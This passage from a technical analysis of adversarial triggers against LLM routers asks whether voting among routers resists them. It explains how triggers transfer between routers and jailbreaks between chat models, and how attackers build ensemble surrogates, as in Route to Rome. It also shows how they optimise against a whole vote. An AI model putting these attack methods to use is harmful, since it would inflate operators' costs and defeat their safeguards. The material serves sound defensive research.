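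The 6% figure also depends heavily on the routers failing independently, and the data give some reason to doubt that they do. Zhang and colleagues used harmful questions both in plain form and inside four kinds of jailbreak. Triggers worked better on the plain questions and on short, readable jailbreaks, and they almost never worked on the BERT classifier or similarity-weighted ranking when the jailbreak consisted of nested fictional scenes. Shared weak spots like these would make the routers fail together more often. Without assuming independence, the individual rates are consistent with the vote failing on anywhere from 0% to 24% of the prompts. Even 24% is below the average for a single router, so the vote looks more promising here than against rising costs. But an attacker could still do better with score-based triggers, which fooled matrix factorisation on 92% of the harmful prompts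 and similarity-weighted ranking on 45%.

### When a vote of three could help

Shafran and colleagues measured transfer between every pair of the same four routers and found that it depended heavily on the surrogate. In one experiment, the attacker used one router as the surrogate to find a new trigger for each query, then used that trigger on the other three. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for 100 exam questions from MMLU. The last column is again calculated for three voters that fail independently.

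| Surrogate | Success on each of the other three | Average of the three | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorisation 96, BERT 57, language model 89 | 81 | 93 |
| Matrix factorisation | Similarity-weighted ranking 95, BERT 43, language model 83 | 74 | 88 |
| BERT | Similarity-weighted ranking 74, matrix factorisation 13, language model 83 | 57 | 66 |
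| Fine-tuned language model | Similarity-weighted ranking 77, matrix factorisation 11, BERT 30 | 39 | 30 |

Only triggers made on the fine-tuned language model would do worse against the vote than against an average voter. They fool just one of the other three routers more than half the time, and the remaining two usually outvote it. The vote is a weaker defence against triggers made on the BERT classifier. Matrix factorisation resists them on 87% of questions, but the other two routers usually fail and outvote it.

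The results would be similar if the voters' errors were not independent. Triggers made on similarity-weighted ranking would succeed against the vote at least 85% of the time, whichever questions each voter gets right. Triggers made on the fine-tuned language model could succeed anywhere from 9% to 41% of the time, compared with an average of 39% against the individual voters. A vote would therefore probably help against these triggers, but the rates alone don't rule out its doing slightly worse than the average voter.

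In all four rows, the most resistant router would do better alone than as part of the vote. But which router is most resistant depends on the surrogate, the router the attacker used to make the triggers. BERT holds up best against triggers made on similarity-weighted ranking or matrix factorisation, while matrix factorisation holds up best against the other two kinds. An operator who does not know the surrogate cannot tell which router to use.

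The exam questions were also the defence's best case. On GSM8K and MT Bench, the same calculation gives the attacker a success rate of 78% to 95% against the vote, depending on the surrogate. In all eight cases, the vote does worse than the average of its three members. These rates are based on few eligible questions (about 50 on MMLU and as few as 14 on MT Bench), so differences of a few points mean little.

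Universal triggers follow a similar pattern. On MMLU, triggers made on the similarity-weighted ranking router fooled the other three routers on 66%, 44% and 81% of the eligible questions. If the routers' errors were independent, these triggers would fool a majority vote on 71% of the questions. Triggers made on the fine-tuned language model fooled the other three routers on 53%, 20% and 46%, and would fool a majority vote on 34% under the same assumption.

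An operator can't count on the attacker choosing the least useful surrogate, because all four routers are public. An attacker can make triggers on each of them and keep only those that transfer best to the others. Longer triggers also transfer better. The universal triggers of Shafran and colleagues transferred at an average rate of 70.2% with 10 tokens, 81.3% with 20 and 84.2% with 50, so a group of voters that barely withstands short triggers may fail against longer ones. More recently, *Route to Rome Attack*, by Tang, Yan and colleagues, used an ensemble of routers as the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a single one.

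### Transfer to commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues also tried their triggers on commercial routers in late 2024. They made ten universal triggers on each of the four open routers and added them to the 72 MT Bench questions. The services have probably changed since, but the results are useful because outside developers built these routers and did not publish how they worked.

NotDiamond was the most resistant. When it chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, the triggers moved only 15% to 21% of the eligible questions to the stronger model. But it was already sending 82% of questions to that model, so an attacker had few left to move and the operator was saving little. With a different strong model, the questions split almost evenly, and the attack's success rate was still only 13% to 16%. The triggers also moved 3% to 6% of questions to the weaker model. A router like this could be valuable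 in a voting group, provided the other routers were not all easy to attack.

On OpenRouter, which chose among three models, a trigger worked either on every question that had gone to the cheapest model or on none of them. Nine of the 40 triggers worked, and they raised the cost of the 72 questions from $0.03 to $0.25. An attacker who tries a few triggers and keeps one that works will therefore succeed every time, even though the average success rate across all the triggers was about 23%, which is low compared with the other figures. Average rates can make a voter look safer than it is, and putting 23% into the voting formula would make the whole group look safer than it is too.

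Unify was much easier to fool, with success rates between 79% and 91% depending on the surrogate. Triggers made on the fine-tuned language model succeeded 89% of the time, although they had transferred poorly to the other open routers on exam questions. Unify had trained its quality score on prompts from several open datasets, with a language model judging the answers. So even though Unify's router came from another company and had its own training, it was no safer against these triggers than many of the open routers were against triggers made on one another.

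## Why does a trigger made for one system work on another?

A trigger transfers when two systems react to the same misleading signs in a text. Systems that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up the same signs, even when their designs differ, and shared parts such as a base model increase the overlap. Transfer also requires a vulnerable target, and some chat models have resisted nearly every trigger, including those made for the models most closely related to them.

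### Predictive but fragile features

The main theories come from image recognition, where a change too slight for people to notice can make many different classifiers mislabel a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this weakness to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. Many useful features are not robust, and a small change can reverse them.

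Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use a fragile feature as readily as a robust one. Two classifiers trained separately on similar data are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and a change that reverses these shared features fools both.

To check that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier put it in a wrong class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with incorrect labels. Yet a classifier trained only on these pictures correctly identified 63.3% of normal test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures from the same class received the same wrong label, so everything a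 person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

A further experiment connects these features with transfer. Ilyas and colleagues made the altered pictures with a network called ResNet-50 and used them to train five networks of different designs. Attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the pictures. Five designs is a small sample, and a correlation can't rule out other explanations. But another researcher, Nakkiran, added evidence for the connection by constructing alterations that did not transfer and finding that classifiers could not learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some attacks work in other ways.

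If the weakness lies in the data, a new architecture will not necessarily remove it. Three voting models with different designs may all learn the same fragile features.

### Gradients that point the same way

Shared features explain why two classifiers might have a weakness in common, but not how much of an attack carries over. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives an approximate answer using the gradient of a classifier's score, which lists how fast the score rises as each part of the input changes and so points in the direction of steepest rise.

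Suppose an attacker may move the input by a distance ε. The best small change against the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, ĝ:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖,

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. If the target's gradient is g, the same change raises the target's score by approximately

δ · g = ε ‖g‖ R, with R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖).

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if a change that raises one score lowers the other. (Demontis and colleagues state the result for the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. For a router under attack, the score plays the same role.)

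Suppose routers score a query on only two properties, the rarity of its words and the number of technical terms. If an attacker with ε = 1 makes a trigger on a surrogate with gradient (3, 4), the trigger changes these properties by (0.6, 0.8).

| Router | Gradient | Alignment R | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| Target A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Target B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
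| Target C | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.48 |

If each target's score starts 1 point below the threshold, the trigger fools only A, and B and C outvote A. B resists this trigger because it responds to other changes, but an attacker who had used B as the surrogate could have raised its score by 5 points. C responds weakly to every change, and no change of this size can raise its score by more than 0.5 points. B therefore helps the vote only if the attacker's surrogate responds to different changes than B does, while C helps against any attack of this strength.

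Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten eights and nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, using six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The attacker never queried the target. The better aligned two classifiers were, the closer the transferred attack came to matching a direct attack on the target, a statistically significant relationship. Attacks built on surrogates trained on a fifth of that data transferred about as well. An operator who trains three voters on separate thirds of one dataset should therefore not expect them to have different weaknesses.

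Random forests are relevant here because each one already combines the decisions of many trees (30 in these tests). On the digits, the attacks changed almost every pixel, so they usually affected something that each tree relied on, and the forests were easy to fool. The forests were much harder to fool in a second test, on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 possible features to an app and was therefore unlikely to affect every tree. A trigger is also a small addition, but routers lack this protection because each one processes the whole query, including the trigger.

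The formula applies less directly to text. An attacker replaces whole words, which is not a small change, and two routers may convert words into numbers so differently that their gradients are not directly comparable. A practical substitute would be to make the same word changes to both routers' inputs and see whether their scores rise and fall together.

Alignment also cannot explain why transfer often works better in one direction. The alignment measure R is the same whichever classifier is the surrogate, yet on exam questions triggers transferred far better from the matrix-factorisation router to the fine-tuned language model than the other way round. The formula can account for some of this difference, since a target with a larger gradient reacts more strongly. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates usually produced more transferable attacks, because the scores of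 complex ones varied more with the particular training sample. They warn against comparing complexity between different learning methods, however, so this finding may not apply to the fine-tuned language model, even though it is by far the largest of the four routers.

### Overlapping sets of directions

An attacker does not have to follow the gradient exactly. If a change needs only a fraction α of the steepest possible rise to cross the threshold, many other directions will work too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, showed that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that achieve this is

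k = ⌊1/α²⌋,

or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. The reason is that the squared cosines of the angles between perpendicular directions and the gradient cannot add up to more than 1. If a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, there are 25 such directions. The more directions work against each of two classifiers, the more likely it is that some work against both.

Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions for pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the first, and 24.87 of those also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, an average of only 15.18 directions fooled the first and 2.24 fooled both. Random combinations still fooled the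 second network 63% of the time, so an attacker needs only a small overlap.

The overlap is large when two classifiers have nearly the same boundary between classes. In one measurement, the attacker had to move an image an average of 1.64 units to fool the surrogate, and the target's boundary was an average of 0.32 units from the surrogate's. With a limit of 5 units, the attacker could move the image far enough to cross both boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues found that boundaries also lay close together across classifiers as different as logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks.

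Attacks don't always transfer, even between accurate classifiers that are each easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues modified a set of digits so that attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models. This shows that voters with separate weaknesses are possible, but they had to alter the data to get them.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transfer in the same terms, with more overlap between more similar models. It adds that finding every overlap may be infeasible because there are too many possible attacks and surrogates. An operator can find triggers that fool several voters, but a failed search does not show that none exist.

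### Why looking difficult fools so many routers

The four RouteLLM routers have different designs, but they all rely mainly on the same votes from Chatbot Arena. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, routers that learn from the same examples should pick up many of the same fragile features.

The definition also suggests what these features might be for a router. Specialised vocabulary and lists of demanding conditions are useful for predicting whether a query needs the strong model, because hard queries often contain them. But these signs are fragile, because an attacker who can add a short string can put them in front of an easy question without making it harder.

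A router has only the text of a query to work from, so it must use signs of difficulty in that text. Without them, it would do no better than chance. Changing the architecture changes how a router processes these signs, but all routers depend on them, so a group of well-designed, accurate routers may still be vulnerable to the same trigger.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues took 1,129 queries that all four routers rated as simple and 1,156 that all four rated as complex, and added triggers to them. They then used dimensionality reduction to plot the fine-tuned language model's last-layer representations of the queries. The triggered queries formed a tight cluster, well away from the ordinary simple queries and closer to the complex ones.

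The plot covers only one router. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because the router calculates its score from this layer, so a trigger that raises the score has to change something there. The triggered queries also remained distinguishable from hard ones, since a detector trained on examples could tell them apart.

Attacks in the opposite direction are a better test. Zhang and colleagues added garbled triggers to exam questions to make them look easier and send more of them to the weak model. With the fine-tuned language model, the triggers instead made the questions look harder, and the weak model's share fell from 50% to 32.5%.

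Readable triggers also fooled routers of all four designs, so a trigger does not have to be garbled to work. On the open-ended questions of MT Bench, readable triggers raised the average perplexity of a query only from 49 to 52, while the garbled, score-based ones raised it to 331. Routers seem to react both to strange wording and to wording that resembles hard questions.

Some routers may still be less vulnerable than others. They may give different weight to the same feature of a query, or learn to ignore an irrelevant opening and respond to the question itself. The commercial router NotDiamond resisted most of the triggers that Shafran and colleagues tried on it, although it too used only the query.

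### Evidence that transfer is unreliable

The strongest evidence against dependable transfer comes from attacks on chat models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that nonsensical strings made on open models could get other chat models to answer harmful requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this claim more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Their main comparison covered 13 open models, and they made 63 triggers in all, using 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates. They measured how many percentage points a trigger added to a model's rate of harmful responses, counting any decrease as zero.

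The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target to be safe. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the responses that people or a scoring model prefer. Triggers made on the groups of models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues added an average of zero points on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Triggers did not transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models in either direction, although the two are closely related.

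Models that had learned safe behaviour only by imitating example responses were much more vulnerable. Meade and colleagues trained one of these models themselves, on the replies of Llama 2 7B. It gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of ordinary test requests, compared with 0% for the original, but it was less resistant to triggers, and those made directly on it succeeded within the first few steps of the search. Transferred triggers also worked well on some of the other imitating models. An operator therefore can't judge a voter's resistance to triggers from its behaviour on ordinary requests.

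These failures don't show that the resistant models had different weaknesses. Triggers made directly on Llama 2 13B added an average of only 4 points on that model, and two of the three triggers made jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 elicited no harmful responses from either. A trigger that barely works on its own surrogate can hardly transfer. These models resemble Target C in the earlier example, which reacts weakly to every change, more than Target B, which reacts to different ones. A vote between them would do well mainly because each model is hard to fool.

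Meade and colleagues also used only one search method and ran it for at most 24 hours per trigger. They do not rule out transferable triggers for these models, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo that Zou and colleagues had found. The models are now several generations old.

Routers are easier to attack than chat models. A trigger for a router only has to push one number past a threshold, whereas a trigger for a chat model has to make it write a harmful answer. The RouteLLM routers were also trained on human preferences only to predict which answer people would choose. Unlike preference optimisation for safety, this training did not reward them for ignoring misleading text. The high transfer rates between routers are therefore consistent with the low rates between safety-trained chat models.

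### Predicting when a trigger will transfer

If transfer depends on both how similar two models are and how vulnerable the target is, it should be predictable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model.

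To measure similarity, they compared how two models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they noted which 100 others lay closest to it in each model's internal representation. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of these neighbour links in the two models, then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|,

the share of all links that the models have in common. The measure ignores scale and orientation, so it also works for models of different sizes.

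A prompt that worked strongly on one model was more likely to succeed on another, and its strength on the first was generally a better predictor of success on the second when the models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. An operator can therefore use a similarity test to rule out poor combinations of voters, but not to confirm that a combination is safe.

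Angell and colleagues measured transfer as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had scored higher on the surrogate than one that failed. This measures how well surrogate scores predict which prompts succeed on the target, not how many do, so a very resistant target could have a high value even if only a few prompts succeeded. That may partly explain why these results look so different from the failed transfer between the two Llama 2 models. The attacks also differed, since many of the 33 jailbreaks rely on role-play or unusual encodings rather than a string found by search.

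A second experiment suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. For three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other, using only the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The imitating models came to represent prompts more like the models they copied, and jailbreaks made on them then transferred better to the originals. Imitation can change other things besides similarity, but the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

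For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 triggers on each of four chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They calculated a "refusal direction" in each model by subtracting its average internal activity for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. Successful triggers mainly pushed a request away from this direction, so that the model represented it less like something to refuse. Requests that were less aligned with the direction to begin with were easier targets.

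Similarity of meaning between two requests mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds that a trigger would work on the second request by about 1.9 on Qwen 2.5, where the effect was largest, and by only 1.06 on Vicuna. Similarity of meaning explained no more than 5% of the variation in success in any of the four models. This helps explain universal triggers. If a trigger pushes almost any text in the same direction, it doesn't need to suit the topic of the query.

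Ball and colleagues also found that triggers made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's triggers did to Llama. An attacker who manages to fool a resistant voter may therefore find it a useful surrogate for the other voters. Routers would show similar results only if they had a direction that represents difficulty instead of refusal. The cluster that Zhang and colleagues found is consistent with such a direction, but a plot of a single router is not enough to establish that one exists.

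### Which shared components make extra voters redundant

Voters with different names can still share the parts that make them vulnerable, most clearly when they have a common base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied several models that developers had fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 2. It used the base model's internal representation of a jailbreak prompt to predict whether the prompt would work on a fine-tuned model that was not used to build the predictor. Predictions from the base model's middle or later layers were right about 75% of the time or more. Fine-tuning had evidently left much of the original weakness in place. Three filters fine-tuned from one base model may therefore give little more protection than one filter, even if each learned from different examples.

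A shared embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a text, can let one trigger work on voters that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose two routers calculate their scores as h₁(e(q)) and h₂(e(q)), where e is the embedding they share. If a trigger t gives an easy query q the same embedding as some hard query q′ (e(t + q) = e(q′)), then each router gives t + q the same score as q′. Either router that would send q′ to the strong model also sends t + q there, however different h₁ and h₂ are. The match does not need to be exact if the scores change gradually with the embedding. Some routers use an embedding from an outside supplier, so an operator should check whether two apparently unrelated voters use the same one.

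Voters that share training data can differ more, because each can represent the text in its own way. But the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues show that attacks can still transfer between models trained on separate samples from the same source, and an attacker with a modest amount of similar data can build a good surrogate. Voters trained on chat queries, exam questions and customer emails would probably have less in common than voters trained on three samples of chat queries.

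The labels are the easiest shared component to overlook. If one language model judges which answers are better, every voter trained on its judgements learns to imitate it, including any tendency to favour the strong model's answer when a question merely looks technical. The imitation experiment of Angell and colleagues suggests that this can make weaknesses more similar even across model families. The RouteLLM routers and Unify both learned from such judgements, which may be one reason triggers transferred so well between them, though the evidence for this link is only suggestive. An operator who combines routers from several suppliers would still need to ask each supplier who or what produced the labels.

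## What happens when the attacker optimises against the whole group?

An attacker who knows that several systems vote can search for one trigger that fools enough of them. When researchers attacked ensemble defences for image classifiers this way, most of the claimed robustness disappeared. Triggers built against a group of systems are also more likely to work on a router that the attacker can't inspect. Early evaluations of ensemble defences reported more robustness than later ones mainly because their attacks targeted a single voter, stalled at the voting step or stopped too early.

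### Changing what the search maximises

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a four-router vote, which failed even though their attacker did not take the vote into account. An attacker who does can keep the same search and change only what it maximises.

Let mᵢ = Sᵢ(t + q) − τᵢ be voter i's margin, the amount by which its score for the triggered query exceeds its threshold. The trigger fools voter i when mᵢ is zero or more. A search against one voter maximises one margin. Against a group, the right quantity depends on the voting rule:

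- Under a majority rule with three voters, the attack succeeds exactly when the second-largest margin is zero or more. With 2k + 1 voters, it is the margin in position k + 1.
- If every voter has to be fooled, the smallest margin matters.
- The sum of all the margins is the easiest quantity to work with, but it matches neither rule.

For example, a trigger that gives three voters margins of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 fools only one of them, but its margins sum to 0.7. Another trigger, with margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.6, wins the vote with a sum of −0.4. A search that maximises the sum would prefer the first trigger. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) review thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and warn against objectives like this, which can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. But they used a simple average against a majority vote of three networks,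 and it worked so well that they did not need anything better.

In the earlier example, the three routers have gradients (4, 3), (4, −3) and (0.4, 0.3), and each is one point below its threshold. A trigger made on a separate surrogate fooled only the first router, which the other two outvoted. If the attacker instead follows the sum of the three gradients, a change of the same size raises the scores by about 4.1, 3.9 and 0.4 points, which fools the first two routers and therefore the majority. The new trigger relies almost entirely on rare words, because both of these routers respond to them. It leaves the number of technical terms nearly unchanged, because the two routers respond to that number in opposite ways.

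### How much harder a vote makes the attack

The same linear approximation shows how much protection different voters can give. If their gradients are all perpendicular, a trigger made on one does nothing to the others. To fool a majority of k + 1 voters, the attacker divides the change equally among k + 1 directions, and each voter's score rises by 1/√(k + 1) as much as it would if the whole change targeted that voter. The attacker can make up for this by making the change √(k + 1) times as large, which is 41% larger for a vote of three, 73% larger for five and 124% larger for nine.

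An attacker needs a larger change to fool voters whose gradients point in partly opposite directions, but with three voters there is a limit to how much larger. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be unit vectors along their gradients. The squared length of u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is 3 plus twice the sum of the three pairwise cosines. Since this cannot be negative, the cosines add up to at least −3/2. At least one pair therefore has a cosine of −1/2 or more, so their directions are at most 120 degrees apart. A change halfway between them is within 60 degrees of both, and raises each score by at least half as much as a change of the same size along that voter's own gradient. So if a change of a given size can fool each voter separately, a change twice that size can fool two of the three together, however different the voters are.

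This holds only while scores respond in proportion to the change, and a trigger made of whole words is not a small, continuous change. A unanimity requirement has no such limit, because no change can push two voters with opposite gradients the same way. Still, the calculation suggests that a majority vote among easily fooled voters will make an attack somewhat harder but won't prevent it.

### Why the trigger also works on systems outside the group

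In 2017, Liu and colleagues proposed attacking several image classifiers at once to make attacks transfer to a classifier the attacker could not inspect. This helps because of the shared features discussed earlier. A trigger made on one surrogate exploits both weaknesses that many systems share and quirks of that surrogate. Exploiting a quirk helps raise only one surrogate's score, so a search that has to raise several scores favours the shared weaknesses, which an unseen system is most likely to have.

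A simple model gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose each system's gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal length, with all parts perpendicular to one another. The alignment between one surrogate and an unseen target is 0.50. Averaging the gradients of five surrogates partly cancels their private parts and raises the alignment to 0.65. With unlimited surrogates, it would reach at most 0.71, because no surrogate contains the target's private part.

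### Route to Rome

Tang and colleagues applied this idea to routers in *Route to Rome Attack*. Their attacker wants the target router to send queries to expensive models, and sees only which model it chooses. The attacker first sends the router 120 ordinary queries, at a cost of $0.98 on a commercial service, and records its choices. The attacker then builds a surrogate from five open-source routers and a small router trained from scratch, and trains the weight of each member until the surrogate imitates the recorded choices. Finally, the attacker searches for a universal trigger of at most 30 tokens against this surrogate and adds it to the end of each query.

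The team tested the attack on seven open-source routers and two commercial ones, with questions from six datasets. They did not use three of the datasets to build the surrogate or the trigger. If the target was one of the five routers in the surrogate, the team removed it from the surrogate first.

Tang and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the share of all queries that reach an expensive model, including those that would have gone there anyway. The table therefore also shows the share without a trigger. The last column converts their rate to the definition used so far, as (share with trigger − share without trigger) / (100 − share without trigger). The converted rate is a minimum, because the trigger may also have moved some queries away from an expensive model. All figures are percentages, averaged over the six datasets.

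| Target router | No trigger | Trigger made on one router | Trigger made on the group | Minimum attack success rate for the group trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 40 | 77 | 89 | 82 |
| Matrix factorisation | 56 | 88 | 95 | 89 |
| GraphRouter | 64 | 63 | 87 | 64 |
| P2L | 67 | 59 | 74 | 21 |
| RouterDC | 72 | 87 | 94 | 79 |
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 27 | 44 | 74 | 64 |

On the two remaining RouteLLM routers, the group trigger raised the share from 24% to 77% for similarity-weighted ranking and from 62% to 81% for the fine-tuned language model.

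The triggers in the third column were made with the method of Shafran and colleagues, using similarity-weighted ranking as the only surrogate. They worked well on RouterDC and on the two targets that share the surrogate's training data. On GraphRouter and P2L, which come from other developers, they were useless or counterproductive. The group trigger also worked on GraphRouter, and it did much better than the single-surrogate triggers on OpenRouter. This is what one would expect if searching against several designs favours weaknesses they share.

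However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the older method. Tang and colleagues gave their attacker 120 observations of the target, while the older method used none. They also placed every trigger after the query, although Shafran and colleagues had designed theirs to go before it. Some targets are also not independent of the surrogate, because when the target was a RouteLLM router, at least one other router from that family remained in the group.

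P2L was the most resistant: the group trigger raised its share by only seven points, and asking the model to think step by step raised it by as much. The OpenRouter result is less certain than its average suggests. Without a trigger, the service's choices on three of the datasets varied so much from run to run that the standard deviation exceeded the mean. On the other three, which had stable baselines, the trigger raised the share from 0% to 31%, from 57% to 61% and from 25% to 93%.

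On OpenRouter, the average price per million tokens rose 2.7 times on exam questions and 2.9 times on RouterArena, a collection of questions for testing routers. The cost per RouterArena query probably rose more, since the average answer also grew from 356 to 740 tokens.

The second commercial target was GPT-5's built-in router. It does not reveal its choices, so the team reused triggers made for OpenRouter on 50 questions and looked for indirect signs of a change of route. A classifier trained to recognise the style of GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode gave the answers an average score of 0.41 without the trigger and 0.69 with it. Answers known to come from the fast mode averaged 0.23, and known "Thinking" answers averaged 0.87. A language model acting as judge also preferred the answers to triggered queries 64% of the time. Both results fit a change of route, but adding a strange string to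 the end of a question could also affect the style of the answer directly. The team checked only that the triggers did not reduce accuracy when GPT-4 answered every query, which does not rule this out.

Tang and colleagues tested one defence, which inserts spaces into the trigger to break up its tokens. It lowered the attack's success rate by ten points in one of six cases and by three points or less in four others. In the remaining case, the attack did slightly better. They did not test a detector or a vote. Their results also can't be combined to estimate how well a vote would work, because they made a separate trigger for each target.

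### Attackers can build groups too

The surrogate in this attack is an ensemble of routers, much like the one a defender would build for a vote. Both sides can download the same open-source routers, but the attacker has the easier job because a defender has to run every voter on every query and wait for the slowest. The attacker needs the group only during the search, which took at most about 26 hours on one GPU, and can then reuse the trigger without repeating it.

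Keeping the voters secret would not solve the problem. From outside, a voting group looks like a single router, because the attacker sees only the query and the chosen model. The attacker can record 120 of these choices and train a surrogate on them, as with any other target. A vote could be harder to imitate than a single router, and Tang and colleagues found that their attack depends on how well the surrogate imitates the target. With 80 observations instead of 120, the share of queries that their trigger sent to the expensive model fell from 87% to 58% on the BERT classifier. But for most of their targets, going beyond 120 observations brought little further gain, so a limit on queries per customer would have to be very strict to help.

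### Ensemble defences that failed

Researchers have studied such attacks for longer on image classifiers, for which they have proposed ensemble defences since at least 2017. They usually measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a defended classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has changed them within a set limit. High robust accuracy is good for the defender, unlike a high attack success rate.

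He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on an image and on two simplified copies of it, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling attacked images from ordinary ones. The informed attacker fooled it on every image.
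- An ensemble of specialists combines one general digit classifier with twenty others that each know only some of the digits, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of attack. For every image, the attacker found a change that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on the same wrong digit.
- The third combination consisted of three detectors from separate research groups, any of which could reject an image. The attacker got past all three by keeping the highest of their alarm scores below the threshold.

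The combinations did make the attacker change the images more. The specialists required 81% more distortion than a single classifier, and the three detectors required 60% more than a network with no detector. Feature squeezing required 23% more than its stronger component alone on handwritten digits. It required less on colour photographs, probably because the search against the single component had not found the smallest change that would work. In every case, He and colleagues judged the distortion small, and for the three detectors they called it imperceptible.

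Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues included three newer ensembles in their review. The most recent case is "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence that combines the layers of one network instead of separate networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, the small photographs described earlier, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

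| Defence | How it combines decisions | Before re-evaluation | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each network answers a different yes-or-no question, and the closest matching class wins | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | Average of networks trained to differ | 48 | 0 |
| EMPIR | Majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5 | 1.5 |
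| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-10 | Robust combination of several layers | 62 | 11 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-100 | The same | 48 | 14 |

EMPIR is the closest to a vote among routers. Its two figures understate the failure, because accuracy fell to 1.5% in the re-evaluation even though the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3.1% of the brightness range, compared with 10% in the original test. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, all the figures are based on 100 test images, and the "before" figures come from running the developers' code against a standard set of attacks. The developers claimed 72% on CIFAR-10 in their paper, using larger models and longer training.

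*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) examines an ensemble in which each network sees the image after a different transformation, such as a rotation or a shift. The ensemble's developers had presented it as robust even to an attacker with full knowledge of it. Liao and colleagues had the 14 networks with reversible transformations vote on images of handwritten digits. The majority was right on 99.7% of the images without an attack, but on only 15.3% after an attack that averaged the changes needed to fool each network.

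Networks with transformations that cannot be undone, such as blurring or compression, did better, reaching about 50% accuracy. However, averaging changes does not work on these networks, so Liao and colleagues used attacks made on an ordinary network outside the ensemble. The 50% accuracy was therefore measured against a weaker attacker. Even so, using 56 of these networks instead of 14 barely improved accuracy.

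*CARE* (2024), a study of classifiers for security tasks, also found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble. It reports that its own ensemble, trained on adversarial examples, resists such attacks. Given the record of earlier defences, that claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

### Attacks that targeted one voter

In many early evaluations, researchers attacked one member of the ensemble and measured how often the same attack fooled the others. This tests transfer, which an informed attacker does not need to rely on.

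The three detectors that He and colleagues combined show how misleading it can be to test a group only with attacks made on single detectors. Attacks made on one detector fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time. For each detector, though, the attacks made on it often failed against at least one of the others, so no single-detector attack could have beaten all three more than 51% of the time. Someone who tested only these attacks would have concluded that the combination stops about half of them or more, but the joint search got past all three detectors.

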